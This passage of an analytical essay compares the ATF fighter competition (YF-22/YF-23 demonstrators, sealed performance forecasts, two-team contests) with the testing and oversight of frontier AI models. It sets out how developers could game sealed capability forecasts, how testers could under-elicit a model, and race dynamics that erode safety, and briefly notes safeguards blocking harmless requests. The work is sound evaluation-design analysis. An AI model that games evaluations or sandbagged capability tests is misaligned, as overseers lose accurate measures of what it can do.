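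Unexpected problems arose even in the airframe. As engineers rearranged the equipment inside the F-22, they had to add bumps to its outer surface, which increased drag. Flight tests during full-scale development also revealed fin buffet, in which disturbed air shakes the tail fins, and investigating it added considerably to the remaining testing. The YF-22 demonstrator had differently shaped tail fins.

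The demonstrators may still have been worth building. The Defense Science Board thought it prudent to fly a prototype of the F-22 because its combination of stealth, speed and agility was new. The F-22's worst later problems were in other areas. That is consistent with the YF-22 having done its job, but also with the basic shape never having been as risky as people feared. The Air Force had developed the F-15 without a flying prototype, but the board judged that one would not have revealed most of that aircraft's later problems.

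### When a prototype gives false confidence

A demonstrator can make a programme riskier if officials treat its results as evidence about a design that has since changed. The US Air Force, for example, flew the B-1A bomber in the 1970s. When it later revived the programme to build the B-1B, defence officials said that the two versions were 70 per cent the same and that the old tests were grounds for confidence. But the B-1B was much heavier, had to fly lower and carried different avionics. The Air Force signed production contracts years before the new version flew, and left no time in the test schedule to fix problems. Testing revealed fuel leaks, engine stalls and faulty avionics. According to Shackelford, the programme met its targets for cost and schedule but not for performance, and the Air Force spent years refitting the bombers.

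Something similar happened with the C-17 transport. Its maker and the Air Force believed that the YC-15, a prototype from the 1970s, had already dealt with much of the risk. But the C-17 was much larger and had electronic flight controls that the YC-15 lacked. Its test programme took about twice as long as planned.

### The A-12, which never flew

The A-12 was planned as a stealthy, carrier-based attack aircraft for the Navy. The Navy at first proposed to buy 858 and went straight into full-scale development on a fixed-price contract. The contractors had not assembled a single airframe when Defense Secretary Dick Cheney cancelled the program in January 1991, just after the YF-22 and YF-23 had finished their flights.

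The ATF and the A-12 were stealth aircraft of the same period. The ATF had demonstrators and eventually entered service, while the A-12 had none and collapsed, which suggests that demonstrators may have made the difference. The winning contractors for the A-12 had little experience with stealth or composite materials. They had counted on using technology from the B-2 bomber, but secrecy rules kept the two programmes apart, so they had to develop it themselves. If they had been required to build one aircraft first, they might have learned early, and for much less money, that they could not deliver the A-12 at the agreed price.

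But the A-12 differed from the ATF in many other ways, any of which might explain the result. The losing team had refused to accept a fixed price for such a risky project and had submitted a much higher bid, so at least one group of engineers saw the danger without building a demonstrator. In Shackelford's account, the contractors gave the Navy optimistic estimates to keep the payments coming. The Navy's programme manager, who was technically expert and visited the plants often, passed optimistic figures up the chain because he wanted the programme to continue. Secrecy kept senior officials from checking them. The A-12 therefore failed at least partly because people held back what they knew. A demonstrator might have helped with that too, since officials would have noticed if the aircraft wasn't ready to fly, but stricter auditing might also have exposed the problems.

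The A-12 is also only one case, so its failure doesn't show how often programmes without demonstrators fail. The Super Hornet had no demonstrator either, and its programme went more smoothly than the F-22's. Its managers had studied the A-12 closely and took care to share cost and schedule data with the Navy, so they may have gained more from the A-12's failure than they would have from a prototype.

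### What premise 1 can claim

The evidence does not show that building demonstrators generally makes a programme cheaper or faster. Demonstrators could still be worthwhile, because the benefit needed to justify them is too small to detect in data like these. The two ATF airframe contracts came to about a fortieth of the estimated cost of 750 aircraft, excluding the engines and the companies' own money. At that price, the phase would pay for itself if it had a one in four chance of preventing a 10 per cent overrun. That is an average saving of 2.5 per cent, which would be hidden by the differences between weapons programmes.

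The cases support a narrower claim, that a demonstrator can reveal a risk if the risk lies in something its builders have built and tried under realistic conditions. Building one is most likely to be worth the money when the design goes well beyond its engineers' experience, because their calculations are least reliable there. The result is useful only while the design stays close to what they tested, and only if someone is willing to change the plan because of it.

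For AI, this favours testing a model much more capable than its predecessors over testing a minor update, which is more like the Super Hornet. It also suggests that testing a model without the tools and software it will work with is like flying an aircraft without its electronics. The F-22's electronics failed when crews switched on several systems at once. Similarly, a model that behaves well on its own may cause trouble only when it can run programs, read email and spend money.

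## Testing against a prediction instead of a rival

The Air Force compared each ATF demonstrator's test results with what that aircraft's own engineers had forecast. A buyer would normally compare two aircraft with each other, or check a single aircraft against the contract, but the demonstrators flew different tests and had no detailed specifications to meet. Premise 2 is based on the Air Force's use of forecasts.

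### The sealed envelopes

Each team wrote its own flight test plan, choosing the speeds, altitudes and manoeuvres it would try. James Fain, who ran the programme for the Air Force, told Mullin's team to forecast every measurement it planned to make. The team gave the Air Force its forecasts in a sealed envelope in June 1990, about three months before the YF-22 first flew. Mullin recalls that the flight data were "virtually identical" to the forecasts and that this impressed the Air Force. However, he gives no figures, and he is not an independent source, since the Air Force was testing his team.

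The flights themselves are better documented than the envelopes:

| | YF-22 | YF-23 |
|---|---|---|
| Flights | 74 | 50 |
| Hours in the air | 92 | 65 |
| Supersonic cruise with Pratt & Whitney engines | Mach 1.43 | Mach 1.43 |
| Supersonic cruise with General Electric engines | Mach 1.58 | above Mach 1.6 |

Mach 1 is the speed of sound, and all four speeds are for flight without afterburner. Some accounts put the YF-23's highest such speed at Mach 1.72, but Landis writes that the top figure has never been made public.

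These results would be misleading if read as a contest. Lockheed flew more often because it had planned a busier programme. Both designs went faster with the General Electric engine because General Electric had already raised its thrust to about 35,000 pounds, while the Pratt & Whitney engines on the demonstrators still gave about 30,000. Engineers can allow for such differences in a forecast because they know which engine the aircraft will have. Comparing the forecast with the flight then shows how well they understand their own design.

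The Air Force cared about this because it had to decide whether to believe the performance figures for an F-22 that had not yet been built. A team's methods were more likely to be right about that aircraft if they had correctly predicted how the team's prototype performed.

The inference gets weaker as the two designs diverge. It is a modest step to apply methods that have just worked on a wing swept at 48 degrees to one swept at 42. But the F-22's fin buffet appeared on tail fins with a different shape from the demonstrator's.

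The envelopes also covered only what the engineers thought to forecast. Landis describes the YF-23s' performance data as excellent, but the outer layer of a windscreen cracked at Mach 1.5 on one aircraft, and about a month later the same thing happened on the other. On the second aircraft's third flight, a blocked air line let pressure in the fuel tanks build to their structural limit. Quick work in the control room helped the pilot land before anything broke. The team could have lost the aircraft even if it had forecast every speed and turn rate correctly.

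### Scoring a forecast

A simple formula, offered here as an illustration and not as the Air Force's method, expresses how surprising a result is:

score = (observed value − predicted value) ÷ stated uncertainty

The stated uncertainty is the typical size of error the forecaster expects. If forecasters are honest and their errors follow a bell curve, about two thirds of their scores will fall between −1 and +1, and about 95 per cent between −2 and +2.

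In an invented example, a team predicts that its demonstrator will cruise at Mach 1.50, with an uncertainty of 0.04, and it reaches Mach 1.56. The score is 0.06 ÷ 0.04, or +1.5. The engineers slightly overestimated the drag, and the customer gets a faster aircraft than it expected.

The same calculation works for an AI model. In an invented example, a developer predicts that its new model will complete 30 per cent of the tasks in a hacking test, with an uncertainty of 5 percentage points. Outside testers measure 48 per cent, so the score is 18 ÷ 5, or +3.6. Chance alone would produce a miss that large in fewer than one forecast in a thousand.

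Beating the forecast is good news for the aircraft but a warning for the model, because the developer planned its safeguards, list of early users and protection of the weights for a model less capable at hacking. Mythos Preview, which beat Anthropic's earlier trend, was a mild case of this.

A large score in either direction also means that the engineers have misunderstood something. An aircraft at +3.6 should worry its designers, because the same unexplained error might work against them in the production version. A model's score of −3.6 isn't reassuring either, because the testers may simply have gotten less out of the model than a determined user would. A sensible rule would therefore be to hold the release after a result far above the forecast, and to repeat the test with more effort after one far below it.

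If a developer predicts 95 per cent with an uncertainty of 5 points, even a perfect result scores only +1, so a test that models have nearly mastered cannot trigger the alarm. Mythos Preview had nearly mastered many of Anthropic's tests. Sealing a forecast is useful only if the test leaves room for the model to beat it.

### What developers can predict

Developers are best at predicting a model's loss, also called log-perplexity, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. A tester takes the probability the model assigned to each word, or piece of a word, that came next in the text, and averages the negative logarithms of those probabilities. A perfect predictor would score zero.

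OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the classic demonstration. The company trained a series of small models by the same method as GPT-4 and fitted their losses to the curve L(C) = aCᵇ + c. Here C is the compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, and c is the loss that would remain however much compute the developer used. The exponent b is negative, so loss falls as compute rises. None of the small models used more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI used the curve to predict the model's final loss, and the prediction was almost exactly right.

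OpenAI also forecast how often GPT-4 would solve the problems in a coding test, using models with at most a thousandth of the compute, and recorded its forecasts before training ended. The forecasts were mostly accurate, although OpenAI had excluded the 15 hardest problems and GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. This is the closest thing AI developers have published to the ATF envelopes, because engineers tested a method on small models, recorded what it predicted for the large one, and then checked the result.

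Loss has since become less informative about the finished model. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems and write code. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, considers loss a good way to forecast a model's strength after pre-training. Later training can matter just as much. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of general capability. Even a perfect forecast of o3's loss could therefore have missed most of what made it better.

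OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Nearly all the progress between the two models therefore came from later training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a study for the evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Anyone who had extended the old line would have predicted only about a seventh of the improvement. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI measured loss on a small amount of text and that one researcher suspects the change in slope is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

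A developer can forecast a model's loss correctly and still not know what the model will be able to do, just as an aircraft designer can forecast an engine's thrust without knowing whether the aircraft will fly. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that developers should use loss as a shared measure of progress. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. He then adds, "I don't know what those capabilities will be" (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

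### Why compute is a weak guide

Training compute is an attractive basis for forecasts because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before it starts. But an outsider who knows or guesses only the number of operations cannot tell how much capability the developer gained from them. In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the company's 2026 Claude models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and that outsiders had generally overestimated the figure, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. He attributed much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms and not just to more compute.

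McCandlish still regards compute as an important foundation of AI research, and "most" is consistent with the largest models having used more. The problem is that the capability gained from a given amount of compute depends on the training method. *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, from the research institute Epoch AI, makes a similar point about reasoning training.

This is a good argument for asking the developer for the forecast. Its staff know which algorithms they changed and can measure the effect on small models, as OpenAI did in 2023. Comparing a model with its developer's forecast also avoids a problem with comparing losses between companies. Davidmanheim observes that Anthropic's models split text into more pieces per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per piece without making them better.

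### How forecasters have done

For tasks that people care about, most public forecasts come from outsiders, and their record is mixed. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median answers in a survey with what models achieved that year. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40 per cent and the result was 40.7. On OSWorld, which tests simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60 per cent. Epoch AI later revised the best result from 66.3 per cent to 72.6, which doubled the error. The largest error was on Cybench, which tests hacking, a skill for which a result above the forecast is dangerous. The forecast there was 20 points too low.

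Over a longer period, forecasters did worse. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts by several groups, including Todd's own. The general public and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record on geopolitical questions) underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and most of what they expected within six months took between six and 18 months.

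Some of the misses were very large. In August 2025 Todd forecast that AI would reach 32 per cent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, higher than most people's forecasts. Models had reached 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI's solution to such a problem in September 2026, which Todd had given a 7 per cent chance of happening by the end of 2027.

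Todd's explanation for the errors is useful to anyone designing a sealed forecast. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last, so Todd often guessed halfway between the old and new trends. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a 90 per cent speed-up from April 2024 on its index of general capability, roughly coinciding with the rise of reasoning models. Todd also misread scores at the low end of a benchmark, where going from 2 per cent to 4 is as big a step as going from 10 to 20, because both double the score. By the end of 2025 Todd had corrected both mistakes, and the later forecasts were more accurate.

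The forecasters in Todd's results were predicting a whole industry's progress a year or more ahead. A developer that seals a forecast shortly before a test has a much easier task, since it knows the model's size, its training and how smaller related models performed. Todd's results are therefore weak evidence of how accurate such forecasts would be, but better evidence of which way they would miss. If forecasters keep predicting too low, a tester should expect positive scores on dangerous capabilities too, and could correct for them. For example, if a developer's last five forecasts averaged +2, the tester has reason to plan for more capability than the sixth predicts.

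### Forecasting rare behaviour

Some dangerous behaviour is so rare that an ordinary test will miss it. If a model never misbehaves in 1,000 trials, the result shows with 95 per cent confidence only that the true rate is below about 3 in 1,000. At a million uses a day, that would allow up to about 3,000 incidents daily.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how a model would behave on prompts beyond those they tested. For each of many prompts, they calculated the probability that a model would respond harmfully, such as by helping with a dangerous chemical synthesis. Most of these probabilities were tiny, but the highest ones rose in a regular pattern as the researchers added prompts. By extending that pattern, they could predict the worst cases among up to 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested.

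This kind of forecast would suit an envelope well, because the developer could submit it before release and later check it against monitoring of real use. But the method extrapolates from a sample of prompts to more prompts of the same sort. The pattern may no longer hold if users find a new way of asking or the developer gives the model new tools.

### Gaming the forecast

A developer that wants to avoid alarming scores can simply claim to be very uncertain. In the invented hacking example, an uncertainty of 20 points instead of 5 would turn a score of +3.6 into a harmless +0.9. Testers can discourage this with a penalty that also charges for vagueness:

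penalty = score² ÷ 2 + ln(uncertainty)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. With the same prediction of 30 per cent, the penalties would be:

| Observed result | Uncertainty of 5 points | Uncertainty of 20 points |
|---|---|---|
| 32% | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| 48% | 8.1 | 3.4 |

The padded forecast does better when the result is a surprise and worse when it is not. Suppose the developer's errors have a typical size of s, and it states an uncertainty of u. Its average penalty will be s² ÷ (2u²) + ln(u), which is lowest when u equals s. Over many forecasts, then, the developer does best by stating its uncertainty accurately. A developer that makes only one or two forecasts a year might still decide that padding is worth the higher average penalty, so the tester should also limit the uncertainty it will accept.

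A prediction in words is easier to keep vague than one in numbers. For example, a prediction that a model will be "somewhat better at cyber tasks" is compatible with almost any result. To be testable, a forecast has to specify the tasks, the tools available to the model, the number of attempts and the time allowed. The tester should choose at least some of the tasks, because a developer that writes its own list, as the ATF teams wrote their flight plans, can leave out whatever it finds hard to predict.

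A developer could also deliberately predict too high a score. If it predicts 60 per cent on the hacking test and the model scores 48, the model looks less dangerous than expected. The ATF teams had less room to skew their forecasts, because a forecast that was too high would have led to an embarrassing shortfall in flight, and one that was too low would have made their aircraft look less attractive than the rival's. For a dangerous capability, the tester has to give the developer a reason not to predict too high. It could require safeguards for the predicted level or the observed one, whichever is higher. A developer that predicted 60 per cent would then have to prepare the safeguards needed for a model that scores 60, even if its own model scored 48.

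The hardest kind of cheating to prevent is looking at a result before predicting it. Nobody could measure the YF-22's speed before it flew, so an envelope handed over in June had to contain a real forecast. An AI developer, however, can run a test on a checkpoint and present the result as a prediction. Asking for the forecast before the final training run starts would help, as would keeping the test questions secret from the developer until the evaluation. But an earlier forecast will be less certain, and the developer can't forecast its results on a secret test without knowing something about it. Giving the developer a few sample questions and a description of the rest might be a workable compromise.

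### Current practice

No frontier developer appears to give an outside tester its forecasts of a model's dangerous capabilities before the evaluation. OpenAI recorded its GPT-4 forecasts in advance, but it kept them in-house and scored the results itself. The loss curves that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026 describe models they had already trained.

Anthropic may soon have people who could hold the sealed envelope. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a plan to place evaluators from several outside organisations inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. The evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor key measurements. Their access could also let them find out when a training run began and whether anyone had already tried the test, which the holder of the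 envelope would need to know.

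## Two teams and limited competition

Premise 3 is that two teams under limited competition work better than one team or an open race. The Air Force paid for a second team because it wanted an alternative if one design failed and a choice at the end. Sealed predictions do not require a second team, because a tester can score a developer's predictions without looking at anyone else's product.

### What the Air Force limited

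Seven companies bid and two teams went forward. The teams' flight test plans had no test points in common, and the YF-22 and YF-23 never flew against each other. According to Landis, the two types flew together only once, in a 15-minute formation on 18 December 1990.

The teams also learned little about each other. General Electric and Pratt & Whitney supplied engines to both sides and had to keep each side's secrets. Mullin's team did not try to find out what Northrop was doing, because it thought its time was better spent on what the Air Force wanted.

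One team would get the contract for full-scale development, and the other would get nothing back for its investment. *Acquisition Reform* (Fullerton, Linster and colleagues, 1999) calls the ATF a flyoff in passing. The term is accurate in that two sets of aircraft flew and the Air Force chose between them after it had the flight data. It is misleading if it suggests that the faster or more agile aircraft was bound to win.

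### Who paid for the contest

The $691 million contracts were fixed-price, so the companies had to pay for any overrun. Lockheed's chief executive accepted those terms in July 1986, when his staff thought the work would probably cost $1.2 billion. In June 1987 Mullin told Lockheed's board that the three partners would have to contribute $405 million between them. They contributed $675 million, two thirds more. Northrop and McDonnell Douglas put in about $650 million.

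Published totals differ. In *F-22 Raptor Aircraft Program*, a briefing for Congress, Bolkcom (2002) says that each team reportedly spent more than $1 billion of company money. That figure and Mullin's may cover different spending. Mullin estimates that subcontractors on the Lockheed side invested another $200 million, and that the partners and major subcontractors spent about $400 million on buildings and equipment. With those sums included, the total is nearly $1.3 billion.

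The companies spent their own money because the contracts at stake were so large. Bolkcom puts the contracts that Lockheed and Pratt & Whitney received in August 1991 at $11 billion, with production still to come. The fixed price capped what the government spent on the competition, but each team could still try to outspend the other, and both put in nearly as much as the government gave them.

### Other fighter contests

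The Air Force has run several contests between two finalists, and has compared them in different ways.

| Contest | Finalists | Basis of comparison | Stated reason for the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightweight Fighter, 1974–75 | YF-16 and YF-17 | Separate test programmes, with Air Force pilots flying both types | Measured performance |
| ATF, 1990–91 | YF-22 and YF-23 | Separate test programmes, with a prediction for each aircraft | Confidence in cost and management |
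| Joint Strike Fighter, 2000–01 | X-32 and X-35 | Flight demonstrations and proposals | Best value |
| F-47, 2019–25 | One Boeing and one Lockheed demonstrator | Mostly secret | Mostly secret |

The Lightweight Fighter contest came closest to a true flyoff, although each company ran its own year of tests. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Legacy of the Lightweight Fighter Competition* (2016), groups of test pilots rotated between the two types, and their reports drove the decision. The same pilots could therefore compare the two aircraft. When the Air Force chose the YF-16 in January 1975, its secretary cited better agility, acceleration, turn rate and endurance.

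The loser of that contest, the YF-17, was developed into the F/A-18 for the Navy, which preferred two engines for flying from carriers. A second team can leave the government with a usable design as well as a bargaining position. The YF-23 did not lead to a production aircraft, and both prototypes ended up in museums.

The Joint Strike Fighter contest began with three designs, one each from Boeing, Lockheed Martin and McDonnell Douglas. The Pentagon planned to narrow them to two after the 1996 presidential election (Tirpak, *Strike Fighter*), and in 2001 it picked Lockheed's X-35 over Boeing's X-32. *A Strike Fighter for the Future*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, includes among the selection criteria the contractor's past performance and the aircraft's likely lifetime cost, as well as the design's technical merit and the flight tests. At the *Briefing on the Joint Strike Fighter Contract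 Announcement*, the Secretary of the Air Force called both demonstration programmes very good and said the choice rested on strengths, weaknesses and degrees of risk. About 250 people took part in the selection. The decision was much closer to the ATF decision than to the one in 1975.

The public knows least about the F-47, whose contract Boeing won in March 2025. Rogoway (2025), in *F-47 Was Born Out Of Secret X-Planes Built By Both Boeing*, reports that one company's demonstrator first flew in 2019 and the other's in 2022, and that each flew several hundred hours. The two YF-22s flew 92 hours in total. Rogoway presumes that the Air Force compared the two companies' F-47 demonstrators more or less head to head, but no official account confirms it.

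The ATF program was distinctive in measuring each team's results against that team's own forecast, while basing the final choice heavily on factors that flight tests could not measure. Having two finalists and letting them test separately was not unusual.

### Why Lockheed won

When Donald Rice announced the winner, he said neither prototype was significantly more manoeuvrable or stealthy than the other, according to Bolkcom. He said the F-22 would be more reliable and easier to maintain, and he stressed the Lockheed team's plans for management and production. Aviation writers usually describe the YF-23 as the stealthier and faster aircraft and the YF-22 as the more agile. Rice and these writers could both be right if the differences were real but small compared with the margin by which each aircraft met the requirements, but the figures needed to check this remain secret.

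Past performance probably influenced the decision a good deal. Lockheed had delivered the F-117 and seen it succeed in the Gulf War a few months earlier, while Northrop was struggling with the cost and schedule of the B-2 bomber. The Air Force did not publish how much weight it gave to past performance, so outside observers have inferred the link. But it fits the first round, when the Air Force judged how the companies worked, four years before it had any flights to judge. In November 1986 the programme office's chief engineer explained to the winners how they had scored, and Mullin concluded that Lockheed's systems engineering and detailed plans for reducing risk had helped it into the final.

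In the optional tests, the YF-22 fired two types of missile from its internal bays, while the YF-23 had a weapons bay but fired nothing. The firings were a worthwhile test because a missile leaving an internal bay has to cross disturbed air without hitting the aircraft. Dick Hardy of Boeing credited the win of his team's YF-22 partly to the missile bays and partly to flight at a high angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. He described the YF-23 as limited at high angles. It reached 25 degrees in testing, though its chief test pilot maintained that it could have gone much higher.

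If the pilot was right, Northrop lost credit for an ability it chose not to show. A customer that lets teams pick their tests should decide in advance how to treat a missing result. Ignoring it rewards a team for skipping tests that might go badly. Counting it as a failure pushes both teams to run every test the other might run, which gradually turns the contest into a flyoff. The Air Force does not seem to have settled this before the flights. The same problem would arise if AI developers volunteered different evaluations.

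No one can now separate the effects of the missiles, the management record and the proposals on the Air Force's decision. The evidence supports the view that the demonstrators served as a qualifying round. Both passed, and the Air Force then chose mainly based on which team it trusted to do the next job.

### What a second team is worth

Having two teams to choose from improves the result a customer can expect. Suppose the quality of each team's result follows a bell curve with the same average and the same standard deviation, a measure of how widely results spread. The customer can expect an average result from one team, but if two teams work independently, it can expect the better result to be 0.56 standard deviations above the average.

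The better of two results equals their midpoint plus half the gap between them. The midpoint has the same average as a single result, so the expected gain from a second team is half the average gap. The gap between two independent results has a standard deviation √2 times that of a single result, and its average size is 2/√π, or 1.13, times the single-result standard deviation. Half of that is 0.56. For three teams the gain is 0.85, and for four it is 1.03, so each extra team adds less than the one before.

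Rival teams are seldom independent. If they hire from the same universities and buy from the same suppliers, they will share strengths and mistakes, and the customer cannot avoid a shared mistake by choosing the other team. If the teams' results have a correlation of r, the gain from choosing the better one is multiplied by √(1 − r), because the customer benefits only from differences between the results.

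| Expected gain over one team, in standard deviations | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Three teams | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| Four teams | 1.03 | 0.73 | 0.46 |

The customer also has to recognise the better result. If the correlation between test scores and true quality is q, the gain shrinks further, to q times its previous value.

Applying this to the ATF with invented values shows why two teams was a reasonable number. Suppose the standard deviation in cost between teams' designs was 10 per cent of the programme's estimated $54.9 billion cost, or about $5.5 billion. With r and q both at 0.5, a second team would save an expected $1.1 billion, more than the $691 million the government paid for it. A third would save a further $550 million, less than it would cost. If the teams were independent and the tests perfect, even a fourth would save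 more than it cost. The best number of teams therefore depends on r and q, and nobody knows what either was for the ATF.

AI models are probably more alike than fighters. Developers train on much of the same public text, use closely related network designs and hire from one another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that on one leaderboard's data, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. That figure is not the r in the formula, but it also suggests that models are alike. If r is about 0.8, a second AI team would be worth less than half as much as an independent one. A sponsor could make the second team more valuable by choosing a developer with a different method over the one with the second-best score.

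A larger obstacle is that the whole gain comes from rejecting the worse result. The Air Force bought the F-22 and rejected the F-23, but two AI companies that finish testing will normally both release their models. Users can then pick the better one for their purposes, but a criminal can pick the one with weaker safeguards. For that kind of danger, the public gets the worse of the two results, which by the same arithmetic is 0.56 standard deviations below the average. A second team improves safety only if someone can keep the less safe model off the market, or if the comparison leads its developer to fix it.

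### Two rivals or more

Economists call this kind of contest a research tournament. A sponsor promises a prize for the best result at the deadline and does not have to supervise anyone's work. In the economist Curtis Taylor's 1995 model, as summarised by Fullerton and colleagues, a firm can pay a fixed cost in each period to draw one innovation of random value. The firm whose best draw is worth the most at the end wins. A firm's best strategy is to keep drawing until it has an innovation above a certain value, then stop, because another draw would cost more than the extra chance of winning is worth. Taylor proved that a sponsor can get an efficient amount of research by limiting the number of entrants and charging each a fee.

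Companies in the ATF competition had to add their own money to the government's, which worked something like an entry fee. A firm that doubted its own design would have been foolish to put in hundreds of millions of dollars. Fullerton and the economist Preston McAfee studied contests between firms of unequal ability and proposed auctioning the right to enter, so that the best-qualified firms would select themselves. In the published version, *Auctioning Entry into Tournaments* (1999), they showed that for a large class of contests the best number of entrants is two, the fewest that still allows competition. A third entrant reduces each firm's chance of winning, so each does less research unless the sponsor raises the prize.

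Fullerton and colleagues tested Taylor's model on 103 students at the University of New Mexico. The students paid for each draw of a random number between 0 and 999, and the student with the highest number in each group won a prize. Individuals often stopped too early or too late, but total effort and winning numbers came close to the theory's predictions. The students bought slightly fewer draws than predicted in every version of the game except the one with many competitors and a long time limit, where they overspent. The researchers warned that the sponsor of a long contest with many entrants could drive some of them towards bankruptcy.

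Students buying random numbers face a very different task from companies designing fighters. The model also assumes that everyone knows how likely each level of success is, but nobody knew this for a stealthy supersonic fighter, and nobody knows it for a frontier AI model. Still, the warning about contest length is consistent with the Lockheed team's costs, which rose by two thirds over a 50-month contest with only two entrants.

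In *The Cutting Edge*, RAND's history of American fighter development, Lorell and Levaux (1998) concluded that intense competition among three or more firms promotes innovation. They used a database of nearly all the jet fighters and bombers that American industry had developed since 1945. Experience helped companies, but the most dramatic breakthroughs came from secondary or marginal firms trying to catch the leaders. A sponsor that admits only the two strongest applicants could exclude the firm that would make the next breakthrough.

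The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different situations. Tournament theory deals with getting the most effort for the money in a single contest, when the sponsor already knows what it wants. Lorell and Levaux studied an industry over half a century, in which new ideas often came from firms that a sponsor would not have shortlisted. A programme can have many firms at the cheap stage and few at the expensive one. The ATF did roughly this, with seven companies at the concept stage and two teams building aircraft. It also supports the point about outsiders. Lockheed had not won a big Air Force fighter contract since the 1950s, and Mullin believed that neither of the companies building the Air Force's main fighters at the time of the ATF competition finished in the top three of its first round.

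### How a race erodes safety

Tournament theory treats effort as a good thing, but *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models a race in which effort can go into speed at the expense of safety. In the race, *n* teams each try to be the first to build a powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

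A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if another team wins safely, and 0 if any team causes a disaster. Here e stands for enmity, or how much a team minds losing. If e is 0, a team is just as happy for a rival to win safely as to do so itself, and if e is 1, losing to a rival that wins safely is as bad as a disaster.

What the teams do depends on what they know.

Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Reducing safety slightly raises a team's chance of winning, but also the chance of disaster. Weighing the two, every team chooses a safety level of s = μ/(en), or full safety (s = 1) if the formula gives more than 1. More teams (n) and more enmity between them (e) both lower μ/(en).

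If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses s = c/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. Weaker teams choose less safety because they have a larger gap in capability to make up.

If everyone knows everything, only the gap Δ between the two strongest teams matters. When the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can win only by dropping its own safety below s − Δ, which gives it nearly an s − Δ chance of a payoff of 1. If it stays behind, it has an s chance of a payoff of 1 − e. Overtaking is worthwhile whenever s is greater than Δ/e, so the leader has to keep s at or below Δ/e to stay ahead, and a leader with a narrow lead has to be almost as reckless as the runner-up.

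These formulas give the following chances of disaster when e is 1 and μ is 2:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Three teams |
|---|---|---|
| No one's capability | 0% | 33% |
| Only its own | 33% | 50% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 53% |

Adding a third team or giving the teams more knowledge makes the outcome worse in every row. The effect of knowledge is surprising because people tend to assume that openness between rivals builds trust. In the model, ignorance makes everyone safer because no team can tell whether cutting a corner would change the result.

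Knowing rivals' capabilities can also lower the risk, though. If μ and e are both 0.5, two teams that know only their own capability have a 78 per cent chance of disaster, and telling them each other's lowers it to 67, because a team that can see it is far ahead has less need to skimp on safety. The risk is lowest, at 50 per cent, when teams don't know even their own capability, but real developers do. The model therefore supports keeping rivals' capabilities secret from each other when enmity is high and capabilities vary widely, but gives no general rule for other cases. Adding a team can also slightly reduce the risk when enmity is very low and teams know only their own capability, because the winner is likely to be more capable and so has less need to skimp.

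### Whether the assumptions hold

The ATF competition fits one part of the model very well, because it had a single winner and the losers had spent hundreds of millions of dollars for nothing. Yet neither team seems to have skimped on safety to win, probably because of how the Air Force ran the competition. In the model, caution can only hurt a team's chances, but the Air Force rewarded it by favouring the team it trusted to control risk. It also set the schedule, so neither team could win by finishing early. A sponsor who changes the criteria for winning in this way can remove the incentive to skimp on safety without reducing the number of teams or their desire to win.

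Several AI companies sell competing models at once, and a company that loses the lead can regain it a few months later. Losing should therefore matter less than it would in a race for one prize. Because the companies compete repeatedly, they can also respond to each other's carelessness or restraint in ways that a single race does not allow.

The model also understates the risk by assuming that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. In practice, any released AI can, including the runner-up's. If two developers each release an AI with an independent 10 per cent chance of causing serious harm, the chance that at least one does is 19 per cent.

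Safety work does not always slow a developer down. A business that lets an AI system handle its accounts wants one that follows instructions, so some safety work helps sell the product. Other safety work delays a release or makes the product less useful. Anthropic's safeguards for Fable 5, for instance, took months and still blocked some harmless requests. The model of competition describes this second kind of safety work, which protects outsiders more than it pleases customers. A testing phase would be most useful for this kind.

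### Rankings and release dates

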